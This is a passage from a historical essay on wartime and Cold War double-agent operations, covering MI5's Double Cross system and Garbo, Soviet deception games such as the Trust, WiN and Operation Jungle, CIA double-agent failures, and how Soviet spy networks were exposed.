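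MI5 usually opposed executing captured spies because a living spy could answer questions about spies who arrived later. But it accepted that some had to die, partly because the Germans would have found it odd if all their spies had landed safely.

One parachutist, Summer, talked after MI5 promised to spare the life of a friend who was due to follow him. He worked his radio under guard for a few months and tried to kill himself. In January 1941 he half-strangled his only guard and rode off on a motorcycle with a canoe tied to it, apparently hoping to paddle to Europe. The motorcycle broke down and the police caught him at Ely. His escape could have exposed every other case. MI5 told the Germans that he had come under suspicion and fled using his seaman's papers.

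The friend, Tate, gave in under interrogation and sent messages to Hamburg from October 1940 until the day before the city fell in May 1945. The Germans awarded him the Iron Cross.

Interrogators had to work fast because a spy who stayed silent for weeks would look suspicious. But he might hide a warning signal in his messages, as SOE's agents did with their security checks. MI5 therefore changed small things in his first messages, such as how he wrote the date, in case one of them was the signal. Sometimes it sent one message and then faked a radio breakdown to give the interrogators more time.

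### An officer for each agent and a committee for every message

After Summer's escape, MI5 gave every agent a case officer, who was expected to know the agent well enough to predict his moods. Masterman thought no officer should handle more than two important cases at once. A single parachutist might also need a radio operator, two guards and a housekeeper.

The case officer had to keep track of both the agent's real life and the one the Germans thought he was leading. The files on one agent, Snow, filled 35 volumes. If the Germans in Hamburg asked about factories in Wolverhampton, the agent or someone acting for him went there, and he reported only what a nervous spy could have seen. An agent with an imaginary assistant was supposed to meet a real person in that role, so that he could describe the assistant if the Germans questioned him in Lisbon.

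A double agent had to send a lot of true information or the Germans would drop him. MI5 couldn't decide alone what was safe to send, since a message might reveal the location of a factory that the Germans would then bomb. From January 1941 these decisions went to the Twenty Committee, named after the Roman numeral XX, which is also a double cross. It met every week, 226 times in all, and took only one vote. The armed services, MI6 and the civil defence authorities all had members on it or approved messages through it.

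The committee also compared the agents' reports to make sure they didn't contradict each other on anything the Germans could check and weren't too alike.

Getting reports approved could be frustrating. A department might cross out three-quarters of a report on an airfield, and the case officer had to fill the gap. The Americans had the same trouble when they copied the system in France, as Cowden explains in *OSS Double-Agent Operations in World War II*. Their first double agent there, Juan Frutos, worked in the port of Cherbourg but could not get permission to report much of what passed through it. His messages grew longer as he made excuses.

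### What the Germans told each other

Britain's codebreakers could read much of the Abwehr's radio traffic, so MI5 could see whether a handler had passed an agent's report to Berlin and what Berlin thought of it. SOE's Dutch section had no similar way to check on Giskes.

Praise from Hamburg was poor evidence by itself that the Germans trusted an agent, because a handler who had seen through him might keep praising him to deceive the British. But the handler wouldn't normally keep up that pretence in messages to his own headquarters, which he didn't know the British were reading.

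MI5 changed its plans in response to decrypted messages. One case was Brutus, a Polish officer whom the Germans had let "escape" from prison in France on condition that he spy for them. He was loyal to the Allies, but MI5 feared that the Germans might have expected this. They could then assume his messages were false and work out where the Allies were not going to attack. In January 1944, MI5 cleared him for the D-Day deception after decrypts showed that the Germans trusted him.

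Decrypts could also raise suspicions about a double agent. Zigzag, a safe-breaker whom the Germans had trained as a saboteur, sailed to Lisbon in 1943 to rejoin them. MI5 then learned from decrypts that he was going to leave explosives disguised as coal on the ship that had brought him. An officer hurried to Lisbon and found that Zigzag had handed the explosives to the captain.

The check was incomplete because radio decrypts couldn't show what German officers said to each other in person. Secrecy also limited its use. Until the summer of 1942, some members of the Twenty Committee did not officially know the decrypts existed, though they were supposed to help judge which agents the Germans believed.

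### Why MI5 kept the spies in business

Arresting a spy only encourages his service to send another, whom the police may not catch. Masterman's main argument for running the spies was that the Germans would put less effort into building a new network if they were satisfied with the one they had. He gave seven reasons in all:

| Aim | What happened |
|---|---|
| Control the German network | Hamburg relied on agents whom MI5 already held |
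| Catch new spies | The Germans gave new arrivals the addresses of MI5's double agents |
| Learn about German officers and methods | Snow met his Abwehr handler abroad several times |
| Learn about German codes | Snow's code turned out to be the basis of several others |
| Discover German plans | In 1941 the Germans asked less about where Britain stored food and more about prices and rations, which suggested blockade rather than invasion |
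| Influence German plans | In 1943 an agent called Bronx praised Britain's preparations for gas warfare, to discourage Germany from starting it |
| Deceive the Germans about British plans | The D-Day deception of 1944 |

The last aim required patience, because the Germans would believe an important lie only from someone who had told them the truth for a long time. Naval officers might have sacrificed an agent to save one ship, but MI5 preferred to wait, even though it did not know when the invasion would come or whether the system would last that long.

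Knowing what the enemy wanted to learn was useful only if somebody acted on it. In August 1941 the Germans sent Tricycle, one of their best-regarded agents, to the United States with a list of questions. About a third of the list concerned Hawaii, including requests for sketches of the docks and fuel stores at Pearl Harbor. MI5 and the FBI both had copies four months before the Japanese attack.

### How much of German espionage MI5 controlled

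Masterman's claim covers only agents, and only the period from the fall of France in 1940, when travel to Britain became difficult, to the Allied return in 1944. The Germans could also learn about Britain from aerial photographs, intercepted radio messages, prisoners, newspapers and neutral embassies.

MI5 guessed that it controlled the German network before it was sure, because the Germans' supposedly separate agents kept turning out to be MI5's double agents. The Germans used Snow's organisation to pay Summer, and gave Tate the address of another double agent in case he needed help. They also told Tricycle the name of their best and most secret agent in Britain, who was a minor double agent called Giraffe.

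After the war, Allied investigators searched German intelligence records for spies whom the British had missed. Norman Holmes Pearson, an American counter-intelligence officer who had known many of the cases, wrote in his foreword to Masterman's book that the investigators found no reason to doubt the claim, but he gave no details. The historian Christopher Andrew, in *MI5 in World War II*, counts 120 German agents whom MI5 turned, but this figure doesn't show how many it missed.

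At least one spy, Ter Braak, probably evaded MI5. He rented a room in Cambridge in November 1940 and was found dead in an air raid shelter the following April. Masterman thought he had parachuted in, failed to make contact with Germany and killed himself when his money ran out. He does not seem to have told the Germans anything during those five months or so.

The British search for secret radios also had a flaw. The Radio Security Service, which ran the search, reasoned that if a spy could hear Germany's replies, its own listeners could too. Coldspur's *The Mystery of the Undetected Radios*, a long study by an independent researcher, objects that some early spies had only a transmitter. The Germans would have had no reason to transmit to a spy who couldn't receive, so the absence of German signals didn't prove there was no spy. If he had sent anything valuable, though, it might well have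 shown up in decrypted messages between Abwehr stations.

Spanish diplomats and journalists in London were a bigger exception. Some of them spied for Germany and could use the diplomatic bag, which MI5 could not fully control. MI5 fed them false reports through its own agents, but the authorities still considered the Spanish network serious enough to break up in 1942.

The claim therefore holds up well for spies the Abwehr sent to Britain after mid-1940, but it is too strong if applied to everyone who spied there for Germany. MI5 took years to believe it, and kept its agents from telling bigger lies in case an undiscovered spy contradicted them. Masterman later thought this caution had wasted opportunities.

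### Garbo's invented spies

Juan Pujol, a Spaniard whom MI5 called Garbo, had been deceiving the Germans for nine months before Britain employed him. He disliked both fascism and communism. In 1941 he offered to spy for Britain, but officials turned him away three times, according to MI5's *Agent GARBO*. So he went to German intelligence in Madrid and pretended to be a devoted Nazi with official business in London. The Germans gave him secret ink, money and a list of questions. In July he set off for England but stayed in Lisbon.

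He wrote his reports using a guidebook, a map and an out-of-date railway timetable, and claimed that a courier was carrying them from England to Portugal. If the timetable showed a busy line, he reported new defences along it. When the Germans asked about tanks moving south through Hertfordshire and Bedfordshire, he waited a while and then reported seeing some near Guildford, further south.

He also invented three assistants, in Glasgow, Liverpool and the west of England, and charged the Germans for their expenses. His accounts were odd because he couldn't convert pence into shillings or shillings into pounds. He described men in Glasgow who would do anything for a litre of wine, and his handlers evidently didn't know the city well enough to doubt him.

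Early in 1942 decrypts showed the Germans preparing to intercept a large convoy from Liverpool to Malta. The British eventually worked out that Pujol had made up the convoy. They brought him to England that April and paired him with Tomás Harris, a Spanish-speaking MI5 officer.

Pujol and Harris kept adding to the imaginary network. Masterman counted 14 active agents and 11 well-placed contacts by the spring of 1944, MI5 gives 27 sub-agents, and Andrew gives 28. The totals may differ because it was unclear when a talkative acquaintance became an agent. One fictional Venezuelan, "Agent 5", supposedly made a dangerous trip into the Isle of Wight, a story the Germans liked, and later moved to Canada.

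Towards the end of the war, MI5 concluded that imaginary agents were usually better for deception than real ones. Nobody could arrest or bribe them, and MI5 could move them wherever it needed them. The imaginary agent in Liverpool would have been able to see ships gathering for the invasion of North Africa in November 1942, so MI5 invented his illness and death. It put a death notice in the *Liverpool Daily Post*, and the Germans sent their sympathy to his widow.

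Another agent did accurately report a convoy for that invasion, but MI5 timed his letter to arrive too late. The Germans replied that his last reports were "magnificent".

By August 1944 Garbo's organisation had sent about 400 secret letters and 2,000 radio messages. The Germans had paid it about £20,000, almost a quarter of the roughly £85,000 they spent on all the double agents. Some of the money came through Spanish fruit merchants, who paid pounds to MI5 in England and received pesetas from the Germans in Spain.

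### The message of 9 June 1944

The Allies couldn't hide that they were about to invade northern France, but they could mislead the Germans about where and when. Under the plan Fortitude South, they pretended that an American army group under General George Patton was waiting in south-east England to land in the Pas de Calais, the part of France nearest to Dover. Much of this force was imaginary. Garbo's agents and Brutus reported its units piece by piece, while radio operators sent fake traffic and the army put out dummy landing craft.

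Early on 6 June, Garbo was due to tell Madrid that troops near Southampton were leaving for France. The warning would have come too late to help the Germans much but would have shown how well informed he was. The German operator didn't answer at the agreed time. Garbo complained bitterly, and the missed message improved his reputation.

On 9 June, three days after the landings, he sent a long message and asked Madrid to pass it to the High Command at once. He said he had met his agents and that Patton's army group had not moved. He concluded that Normandy was a diversion to draw German troops away before the main attack on the Pas de Calais.

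According to MI5, the Germans accepted this and kept two armoured and 19 infantry divisions in the Pas de Calais throughout July and August. Field Marshal Gerd von Rundstedt overruled Erwin Rommel's proposal to send troops from there to Normandy. Andrew quotes a report in which MI5 told Churchill, four weeks after the landings, that the Germans had meant to move some divisions from the Pas de Calais to Normandy but, because of the threat to Calais, had either recalled them on the way or never sent them.

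It is harder to say how much of this was Garbo's doing. Hitler had long thought the Pas de Calais the likeliest target, and English Heritage's *D-Day Deception* describes the plan's aim as reinforcing a belief that the German command already held. An article on HistoryNet argues that Garbo was probably less important than many people have thought. Masterman considered it pointless to ask which part of the deception had contributed most. He also admitted that double agents were not always the main reason for a success, writing that the Germans had largely deceived themselves about the North African landings.

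The divisions that stayed near Calais are good evidence that the Germans acted on the threat after the landings. But the fake radio traffic and Brutus's reports supported the same threat, so the divisions can't show what Garbo's message did by itself. He most likely helped prolong a mistake the Germans were already making. That could still have mattered a great deal, because the Allies needed those weeks to bring more troops ashore. The Iron Cross the Germans awarded him in July shows that they valued him, but not that he changed their decisions.

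### Why the Abwehr believed its agents

Any Abwehr officer could recruit and run his own agents, and his standing and probably his income depended on how good they seemed. When someone in Berlin doubted an agent, his handler was always his strongest defender. The Germans also nearly always ignored promising recruits MI5 put in their way, but trusted mediocre ones they had found themselves.

German intelligence valued the quantity of reports more than their accuracy. Officers with comfortable posts in Madrid or Lisbon could keep them by sending enough reports, and one told his interrogators after the war that a controlled agent was better than none. Headquarters often did not know who had supplied the reports. Some officers also invented agents. A man in the Iberian Peninsula, code-named Ostro, sold Berlin reports from imaginary spies in Britain. MI5 worried that he might guess the real Allied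 landing place, and considered several ways of getting rid of him.

Garbo's handlers in Madrid became dependent on him. In 1941 they told him his reports were of little use and to leave out his opinions, but by 1944 they were deferring to him on how to run his network. MI5 once had him describe a huge underground arms depot at Chislehurst in Kent, propose blowing it up, and invite one of the handlers to England to supervise. Decrypts showed that Madrid sent Berlin his description of the depot but not the sabotage plan or the invitation. The handlers apparently did not want to risk losing their best source.

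Germany also had no reliable spy in Britain who could have contradicted the double agents. When a report proved false, the Germans could find a reason to keep trusting the agent, which was more comfortable than believing he had been lying for years. If he had reported troops preparing to invade Norway and no invasion came, they could assume that the British had changed their plans or had fooled him with a feint.

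MI5 once tried to get the Germans to discover that one of its agents was a double agent. It ran Scruffy, a Belgian seaman, clumsily on purpose so that they would notice and conclude that the British were bad at running double agents, which would have made the other agents look genuine. The Germans kept trusting him, so MI5 dropped the case.

Masterman noticed that MI5's officers also became attached to their own agents and reluctant to sacrifice them. But other people decided what each agent could say, and the decrypts showed how the agent was doing, so an officer's attachment did less harm.

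The length of Garbo's transmissions should have made the Germans suspicious. In the first half of 1944 he exchanged about four messages a day with Madrid, and Coldspur says that he sometimes stayed on the air for hours. German services were skilled at tracking down secret radios in occupied Europe and could have assumed that the British were too. Coldspur asks why the Germans didn't wonder how he avoided arrest. This was also a problem for MI5, which wanted to find every real secret transmitter while appearing unable to find Garbo's.

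The Abwehr may have underestimated British direction-finding, but the handlers' incentives probably explain more, because anyone in Madrid who raised the question would have cast doubt on the station's greatest success. The Germans are unlikely to have known about the deception, since they would hardly have left so many divisions at Calais if they had.

One Abwehr officer did see through a double agent. Johann Jebsen had helped to recruit Tricycle, who was sure by 1943 that Jebsen knew he was working for the British. Jebsen disliked the Nazis and began to help the British himself. He told them enough to catch Garbo, who was already working for them. If Jebsen defected and Garbo stayed free, the Germans would realise that Garbo was a double agent. The British left Jebsen in Lisbon, and in early May 1944 the Germans tricked him into leaving Portugal and took him to Germany. MI5 had to close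 Tricycle's case and feared that Jebsen would expose the other double agents under interrogation. D-Day came a month later, before the Germans had worked out that the agents were under British control.

The Soviet Union made the opposite mistake by distrusting genuine agents. Anthony Blunt, one of five Cambridge graduates who spied for Moscow, worked inside MI5 and supplied so much material that it seemed too good to be true. In 1943, Andrew writes, Soviet intelligence concluded that all five were part of a British double cross. Moscow did not accept that they were genuine until a few months before D-Day.

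## Resistance groups and agents controlled by communist security services

Giskes and MI5 both took over agents an enemy had sent. Communist security services also ran the resistance organisations that such agents came to join. The foreign sponsor, the couriers and many ordinary members could then be sincere while working for the government they wanted to overthrow. KGB textbooks called this an "operational game". The KGB used these games to learn what Western services planned, plant agents in them and mislead them, as Jürjö (2006) explains in *The Anti-Soviet Resistance in the Baltic States*. Some people it used this way didn't know they were part of a game.

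### The Trust

In November 1921 the Cheka, the Soviet secret police, intercepted a letter from a Russian monarchist in Estonia to exiles in Berlin. The monarchist praised a visitor from Moscow, Alexander Yakushev, an aristocrat who had become a senior transport official under the Bolsheviks. According to Thomas Rid's book chapter *The Trust*, Yakushev had said that opponents of the regime were already at work inside the Soviet administration and that the next government would not come from the exiles.

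Most accounts agree that the Cheka, renamed the GPU in 1922, forced Yakushev to keep saying this on its behalf. He became "foreign minister" of a monarchist underground known as the Trust, which posed as a credit company and called the communists "competitors" in its letters. The nominal chairman was a former tsarist general who accepted the post after the GPU threatened to execute his daughter. Historians still disagree about whether the Cheka invented the organisation or took over a real one, as Roth (2025) notes in *The Trust*.

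Yakushev told the exiles that Russia was about to free itself and that attacks from abroad would only rally people behind the Bolsheviks. This message suited a fake resistance, because an organisation that asks its supporters to be patient doesn't have to show results. Grand Duke Nikolai, the monarchists' leader in France, agreed to cooperate. The staff of General Wrangel, the exiles' main military commander, were harder to convince. One found Yakushev's story too well rehearsed, and another asked how such a large conspiracy could survive among so many police agents.

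The Trust won over one sceptic in Helsinki by getting his brother out of Russia. But the escape showed only that the Trust could get people across the border, which the secret police could do more easily than anyone else.

The Trust's best advocates were people who believed in it. Maria Shults, an exile general's niece, wrote to the British spy Sidney Reilly in January 1925 about opportunities in Russia. That September he crossed from Finland for a short visit, past a border guard who worked for the GPU, and never returned. Boris Savinkov, a revolutionary who had fought both the tsar and the Bolsheviks, had gone back to Russia in 1924 at the invitation of a similar fake group. Vasiliy Shulgin, an exiled journalist, returned safely from a guided tour of the underground. He worried that his book about the trip might expose the Trust, so he let the Trust edit it before publication.

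In April 1927 Eduard Opperput, one of the Trust's leading figures, fled to Finland with Shults and announced that the GPU had controlled it from the start. Foreign governments had been receiving fabricated intelligence from the Trust for years and now knew it was a fake. Opperput and Shults returned to the Soviet Union to plant bombs, and Soviet media reported their executions. But Opperput was reportedly working for Soviet intelligence in China in 1928. His defection may have been the GPU's way of closing the Trust while doing the exiles as much harm as possible.

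The historian Richard Spence thinks the Trust's reputation is exaggerated. He found internal reports complaining of a lack of resources, and points out that Moscow only began to boast about the operation in the 1960s. Roth replies that it didn't have to fool everyone, since Savinkov and Reilly had doubts and were still caught. Roth is right about those two men, but it is harder to know whether Yakushev's advice kept the other exiles from attacking, because they were poor and divided anyway.

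### WiN

Freedom and Independence, known by its Polish initials WiN, was the largest underground organisation in postwar Poland. By late 1947 the security police had arrested the leaders of its fourth national command. They then created a fake "Fifth Command", which lasted longer than the four genuine ones put together. Its organiser, Stefan Sieńko, had been a senior member of the Fourth Command and now worked for the police, according to *Kroków siedem do końca*, Siewierski's review of a book on the affair. Three security officers shared the pseudonym of its supposed leader, "Kos" (Blackbird), according to *70. rocznica zakończenia operacji „Cezary”* (Frydrych-Dominiak, 2022).

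WiN's delegation abroad, the CIA and MI6 all thought the Fifth Command was real, as did Adam Boryczka, a WiN colonel who helped the command stay in touch with the delegation. The police also let patriotic Poles leave for training in the West. According to Dąbrowski's *Zaplątani w operację Cezary*, one of them, Stefan Skrzyszowski, had finished a radio operator's course by November 1952 and still suspected nothing.

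The sponsors sent 17 radios, more than $1 million and several hundred kilograms of gold. The CIA also sent its "Volcano" plan, which set out how WiN should destroy Poland's transport hubs and main factories if a third world war broke out. The plan may have been the more serious loss, because the Polish authorities now knew what to guard and the CIA was counting on saboteurs who didn't exist.

By the end, about 100 officers were working on the deception, and it was becoming hard to control. Siewierski adds that the police feared the Americans would see through it. On Moscow's orders, they ended the operation on 27 December 1952 with a newspaper statement in which "Kos" and Sieńko pretended to surrender. The police arrested about 230 people, and the courts sentenced 15 of them to death. Boryczka, arrested in 1954, was also sentenced to death, but he left prison in 1967 as the last prisoner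 of the anti-communist underground. The affair also split the exiles, because it revealed that their political parties had been working with the CIA.

### Operation Jungle

In 1949, in Operation Jungle, MI6 began landing Baltic exiles by boat on the coasts of Soviet-occupied Latvia, Lithuania and Estonia. MI6 mainly wanted military information, while the exiles hoped to help the partisans fighting Soviet rule from the forests.

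In October 1947, before Operation Jungle, a man working for Soviet security posed as a British spy and set up a council of Latvian partisan leaders in Riga, where the police arrested 14 commanders without a shot. For Jungle, Soviet security provided false partisans to deceive British agents. A Soviet Latvian officer, Jānis Lukašēvičs, formed groups of former partisans who had changed sides, and they hosted the agents in the forest, according to *The Game*. Military Heritage Tourism's *Soviet double agents* reports that these groups also fooled some genuine partisans.

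One of the men in the first landing, Vidvuds Šveics, was a Soviet agent. He left the others on the shore and contacted his superiors, and Soviet forces shot three of the group. The next pair of agents went to addresses he had supplied, which belonged to his KGB colleagues. After a later wave of arrests, Lukašēvičs had a message sent to Sweden saying all the agreed safe houses were still secure. Alexander McKibbin, who ran the Baltic operations for MI6, believed it and planned another landing, as Pihlau (2010) describes in *Raadiomängud VI*.

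A false partisan travelled to London and came back with 3.5 million roubles. The KGB in Latvia later counted 13 captured agents and 22 radios. Altogether, the British, American and Swedish services sent at least 42 people to the Baltic states, and most of them died in captivity. Across the Soviet Union as a whole, the CIA sent in at least 85 agents by 1954, and only three returned, according to Turčinskis's *US CIA operations in Latvia*. The CIA suspected one of the three of being a double agent.

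MI6 grew suspicious in about 1953, partly because the partisans' reports contained little that its staff couldn't have found at home. It asked the partisans for water from the Tobol, a Siberian river thousands of kilometres from them and near a plutonium reactor. Genuine partisans in hiding could hardly have got it. The sample that arrived was so radioactive that it could only have come from inside a reactor. In 1956 MI6 sent a last message saying "We can no longer help you".

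The story of the water sample may have been embellished. Lukašēvičs told his version of the operation on Soviet television in 1988. That same year the KGB gave the British author Tom Bower access to surviving agents for his book, according to LSM's *A spectre haunting Latvia*. Vasilevskis (1997), in *Armed National Resistance Units*, found very few documents on the KGB's side of these games. The arrests and the lost agents are better established than the details of how MI6 found out.

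Vitolds Berķis was one British agent who did come home. When an American officer met him in a New York hotel in 1958, Berķis read the man's papers word by word and checked the physical description, according to the CIA's *Debriefing of Vitolds Berkis* (1958).

### The CIA's double agents

Benjamin Fischer, a former chief historian of the CIA, argued that the agency also recruited double agents "on an industrial scale". He counted nearly 100 in East Germany, Cuba and the Soviet Union (later Russia), according to the Washington Free Beacon's *CIA Fooled by Massive Cold War Double-Agent Failure*.

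A Cuban intelligence officer who defected in 1987 said that about four dozen of the CIA's recruits had really worked for Havana. Cuban television showed 27 of them later that year. (The article says the deception went on for 40 years, but Fidel Castro had been in power for only 28.)

Markus Wolf claimed that by the late 1980s his service controlled every CIA agent in East Germany. He had reason to boast, and he couldn't have known about agents his service never found. But Robert Gates, a former CIA director, also said that double agents had duped the agency in both countries, and a former deputy director said the failure had lasted more than 20 years. These admissions matter because Fischer isn't neutral. He sued the CIA in 1996, saying it had mistreated him for criticising its handling of the Aldrich Ames case.

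In June 1985 Ames, a CIA counter-intelligence officer, sold the KGB the names of more than a dozen Soviets spying for the West. After arresting them, the KGB could send the CIA double agents in their place, and Ames could tell it how to make them convincing. In 1995 the CIA admitted that over eight years it had issued 35 reports based on information from double agents and 60 based on information from sources it suspected the KGB of controlling. Some of this information reached three presidents.

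In *Statement to the Public on the Ames Damage Assessment*, the agency's director, Deutch (1995), called it "most troubling" that the readers had received no warning about these sources. The inspector general recommended holding 12 officers responsible, 11 of whom had retired. He also wanted reprimands for three former directors, who said they hadn't known. *Of Knowing and Not Knowing*, a Los Angeles Times commentary from that year, suggested that officials had kept the reports coming because the president would have asked why if they stopped, but it conceded that nobody could prove this.

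The CIA's defence was that the double agents had supplied some good intelligence. This is probably true, since the KGB, like MI5, had to send accurate material if it wanted the CIA to believe the rest. But even accurate reports can mislead if an opponent chooses which facts to include. A reader who knows that a source is controlled can still check the facts and ask why the KGB wanted to pass them on. The White House couldn't do that if nobody had told it that the sources were controlled.

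### A warning the KGB made come true

In May 1987 Aleksandr Zhomov, a KGB officer who supervised the surveillance of CIA officers in Moscow, slipped documents to the CIA's Moscow chief on the night train to Leningrad and offered, on KGB orders, to spy for the CIA. CIA officers had a rule of thumb that the KGB never used its own staff officers as bait, in case they really defected. Aldrich Ames, a Soviet mole in the CIA, had probably told the KGB about this rule. Alexander Orleans reconstructed the case in the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence* (2025).

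In June, Zhomov warned that the KGB was about to send the CIA a series of false volunteers, to leave it no time for real ones. The volunteers began arriving in July and matched his descriptions. Because the KGB controlled both the warning and the volunteers, it could give the CIA what looked like strong first-hand confirmation of what he had said.

The CIA accepted the volunteers, though it knew they were false, because turning them away might have exposed Zhomov. They took up most of the Moscow station's time, as he had said they would.

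Zhomov also provided an accurate list of the agents the CIA had lost, and attributed the losses to clever surveillance and careless CIA work. Orleans found no evidence that this convinced anyone, though it may have given Ames more time. Zhomov gave vague answers to hard questions from CIA staff. The five people at headquarters who knew of the case voted informally on whether he was genuine, and a majority said yes in only about half of the votes. In early 1990 the CIA offered him an escape through Estonia, which it later set for July. He accepted the false passport but never turned up. Orleans considers Fischer's estimate that the CIA paid him $1 million unproven.

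### Why agreement proved nothing

Intelligence officers often test an agent by comparing his reports with those of other agents. This works if the agents are independent, but a service that controls all of them can make their reports agree on whatever it wants.

Suppose a claim has an even chance of being true, and that free agents each judge it correctly 80% of the time, independently of one another. There is also a 10% chance that a hostile service controls all of them and makes them all give the same answer, whether or not it is true. The figures are invented, but they show what happens when every agent supports the claim:

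| Agents who all support the claim | Chance it is true if control is impossible | Chance it is true with a 10% risk of control | Updated chance that they are controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 77% | 10% |
| 3 | 98% | 90% | 18% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 75% | 51% |

Complete agreement among ten agents is weaker evidence than complete agreement among three. Ten agents free of enemy control would all be right only about 11% of the time, so their agreement suggests that someone is coordinating them. A careful service can hide its coordination by having its agents disagree a little, as MI5 did.

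In East Germany and Cuba, there may have been no genuine agents left to contradict the false ones. According to Jürjö, the KGB kept its Baltic games separate from one another so that the failure of one wouldn't expose the rest.

Peace made these deceptions easier to sustain than the wartime ones. When the Allies arrived, SOE's supposed secret army in the Netherlands would have had to fight, and London would have discovered that it didn't exist. WiN's Fifth Command only had to carry out the Volcano plan if a third world war broke out, so it lasted more than four years without being tested in that way.

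Until 1974 the CIA's counter-intelligence chief, James Angleton, assumed that most Soviet volunteers were false, and his distrust paralysed the agency's work against Moscow. A 1971 internal study found that most of the volunteers he had rejected were probably genuine. His successors overcorrected, and some officers refused to believe that their own agents could be under enemy control, especially when promotions were at stake. In 1989 the CIA discarded information from a genuine Russian volunteer, Sergey Fedorenko, because Zhomov's reports had made him look like a KGB plant. Ames was one of the few officers who argued that those reports didn't apply to Fedorenko.

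## How networks of unaware agents were exposed

The Polish security police ended WiN's Fifth Command before the CIA detected the deception. More often, networks end because an opponent finds them. Between 1942 and 1957, Soviet intelligence lost agents in Germany and the United States through a courier who served two spies, a radio message that contained addresses, a wartime mistake with cipher pads, and an officer who was afraid to go home. Most of these agents knew they were helping Moscow. They were unaware mainly of one another, which was supposed to stop one arrest from leading to the next.

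### A courier who served two spies

Harry Gold, an American chemist, began stealing industrial formulas for the Soviet Union in 1935, according to the Nuclear Museum. During World War II he became the courier for Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked on the American atomic bomb and knew Gold only as "Raymond".

Even Moscow found the arrangement too secretive. Spartacus Educational's *Harry Gold* quotes a message in which headquarters complained that Fuchs's information came with every mail but that Gold had sent no report about Fuchs himself. Headquarters lacked precise details of where Fuchs worked and lived, or how the two men would meet again if they lost touch.

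In June 1945, when Gold was due to meet Fuchs in Santa Fe, his Soviet handler asked him to go on to Albuquerque and collect material from David Greenglass, a soldier who worked as a machinist at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory. Gold protested at first because this broke the rules, according to a study guide, Shmoop's *Harry Gold Timeline and Summary*. If he did, he was right, because the detour saved sending a second courier across the country but meant that one man could identify both spies.

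The National Archives' *Fat Man, Little Boy, A Packet of Jell-O* (2011) describes how Gold introduced himself to Greenglass by saying "Julius sent me" and producing a piece of a Jell-O box that matched one Greenglass held. Such a token lets strangers recognise each other without exchanging names, so it was careless to mention Julius Rosenberg, Greenglass's brother-in-law, who had helped to recruit him. But the box may be an invention. According to the International Spy Museum's *Jell-0 Box (reproduction)*, only Greenglass mentioned it to the FBI, and at the trial he couldn't remember the flavour.

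Decrypted Soviet messages led investigators to Fuchs, who confessed in Britain in 1950. Gold told the FBI that he had never been west of Chicago, but agents found a map of Santa Fe behind his bookcase, according to Crime Library. Fuchs, by then in Brixton prison, recognised Gold in a photograph as "Raymond". Gold was already confessing, and he led the FBI to Greenglass, who became a crucial witness against Julius Rosenberg and his wife Ethel.

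If someone else had gone to Albuquerque, Gold couldn't have led the FBI to Greenglass. The FBI might still have found him, since he appeared in the Soviet messages as "Kaliber", but it would have had to identify him without Gold's help.

Separate couriers kept Theodore Hall, the youngest scientist on the bomb project, from being exposed by Gold's confession. Hall had passed secrets to the Soviets before Fuchs did, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets*. The codebreakers still identified him, but the American government kept their evidence secret and never prosecuted him.

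### Addresses in a radio message

German counter-intelligence used the name "Red Orchestra" for Soviet spy networks in western Europe. The members in Berlin reported to Moscow through the Soviet embassy and trade delegation until both closed in June 1941, when Germany invaded the Soviet Union. A Soviet officer had given them radio sets just before he left, but one never worked and another soon broke down.

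Moscow could still reach Victor Sukolov, an intelligence officer in Brussels, by radio. According to the CIA's *The Rote Kapelle* (1979), Moscow sent him Ilse Stöbe's Berlin address on 28 August 1941. On 18 October it told him how to find Arvid Harnack, who worked at the economics ministry, and Harro Schulze-Boysen, a Luftwaffe officer, and listed four other people to meet. Sukolov went to Berlin that autumn, delivered a new radio and arranged for reports to reach Brussels by post.

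Moscow had sent both messages in 1941, and the Germans had recorded them but couldn't yet read them. In July 1942 the Germans used direction-finding equipment to locate Johann Wenzel, a radio operator in Brussels, who revealed his codes after his arrest. According to the CIA's account, those codes let them read the old messages. Other accounts say a German codebreaker had already read the crucial one on 15 July, two weeks before Wenzel was caught.

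The Gestapo arrested Schulze-Boysen on 30 August, according to the CIA, or 31 August, according to the German Resistance Memorial Center's *Harro Schulze-Boysen*. It arrested 118 people in the Berlin case. The CIA counted 51 deaths, including two suicides. Many of those involved were friends who had met to discuss politics and hand out leaflets against Hitler. Harnack's nephew Wolfgang Havemann attributed his own arrest to leaflets and conversations with his uncle. Havemann knew something of Harnack's activities, but he may not have known that Harnack had given Moscow his nephew's name, or that he himself had a code name there.

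Moscow had tried to keep its most valuable Berlin source, Rudolf von Scheliha, separate from the other groups. Scheliha, a diplomat at the German foreign ministry, had been a Soviet agent since 1937 and passed his information to Moscow through Stöbe. But Moscow sent her address to Sukolov over the same radio link it used to send him Harnack's and Schulze-Boysen's. Sukolov also gave a member of their groups a cipher for her messages.

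The separation delayed von Scheliha's arrest by about two months. The Gestapo arrested Stöbe on 12 September, and she withstood about seven weeks of interrogation. In October a parachutist landed in East Prussia with orders to reach von Scheliha through her. The Gestapo caught him within three days and arrested von Scheliha three days later.

Von Scheliha visited Switzerland in September and October to put money in the bank, and he returned to Germany each time. He may have had other reasons to go back, but compartmentalization also makes it harder to warn people, because someone who doesn't know the other members may not realise that the police are arresting them.

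Two groups lasted longer:

- The communist underground group around Anton Saefkow in Berlin kept going until 1944, when the Gestapo arrested about 100 of its members. The CIA thought some of the others probably went on supplying Moscow. A West German source denied that the group had ever had a connection with Moscow.
- Three Soviet radio stations near Lake Geneva used a cipher that the Germans had no way into until December 1942, after Sukolov's arrest, according to the NSA. Swiss police closed the stations in late 1943.

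Rudolf Roessler, one of the Swiss network's best sources, stayed free until mid-1944. His reports went through a cutout to Rachel Dübendorfer, who refused to tell even Moscow who Roessler was. At one point the head of the network told Moscow that the cutout was the source.

Wilhelm Guddorf, a Berlin member of the Red Orchestra, revealed his communist contacts in Hamburg under interrogation, and about 85 arrests followed. The CIA's historians thought the network might have survived the war with better radio communications, but that seems optimistic, since better radio wouldn't have prevented those arrests.

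### The pads that Moscow used twice

The messages to Sukolov gave away one set of contacts. Venona, the American project to decipher Soviet messages, exposed agents in many compartments, because the Soviet stations abroad had to report to Moscow on all of them. The US Army began the work on 1 February 1943, according to Benson's *The Venona Story*, an NSA history, partly out of fear that Stalin might make a separate peace with Germany.

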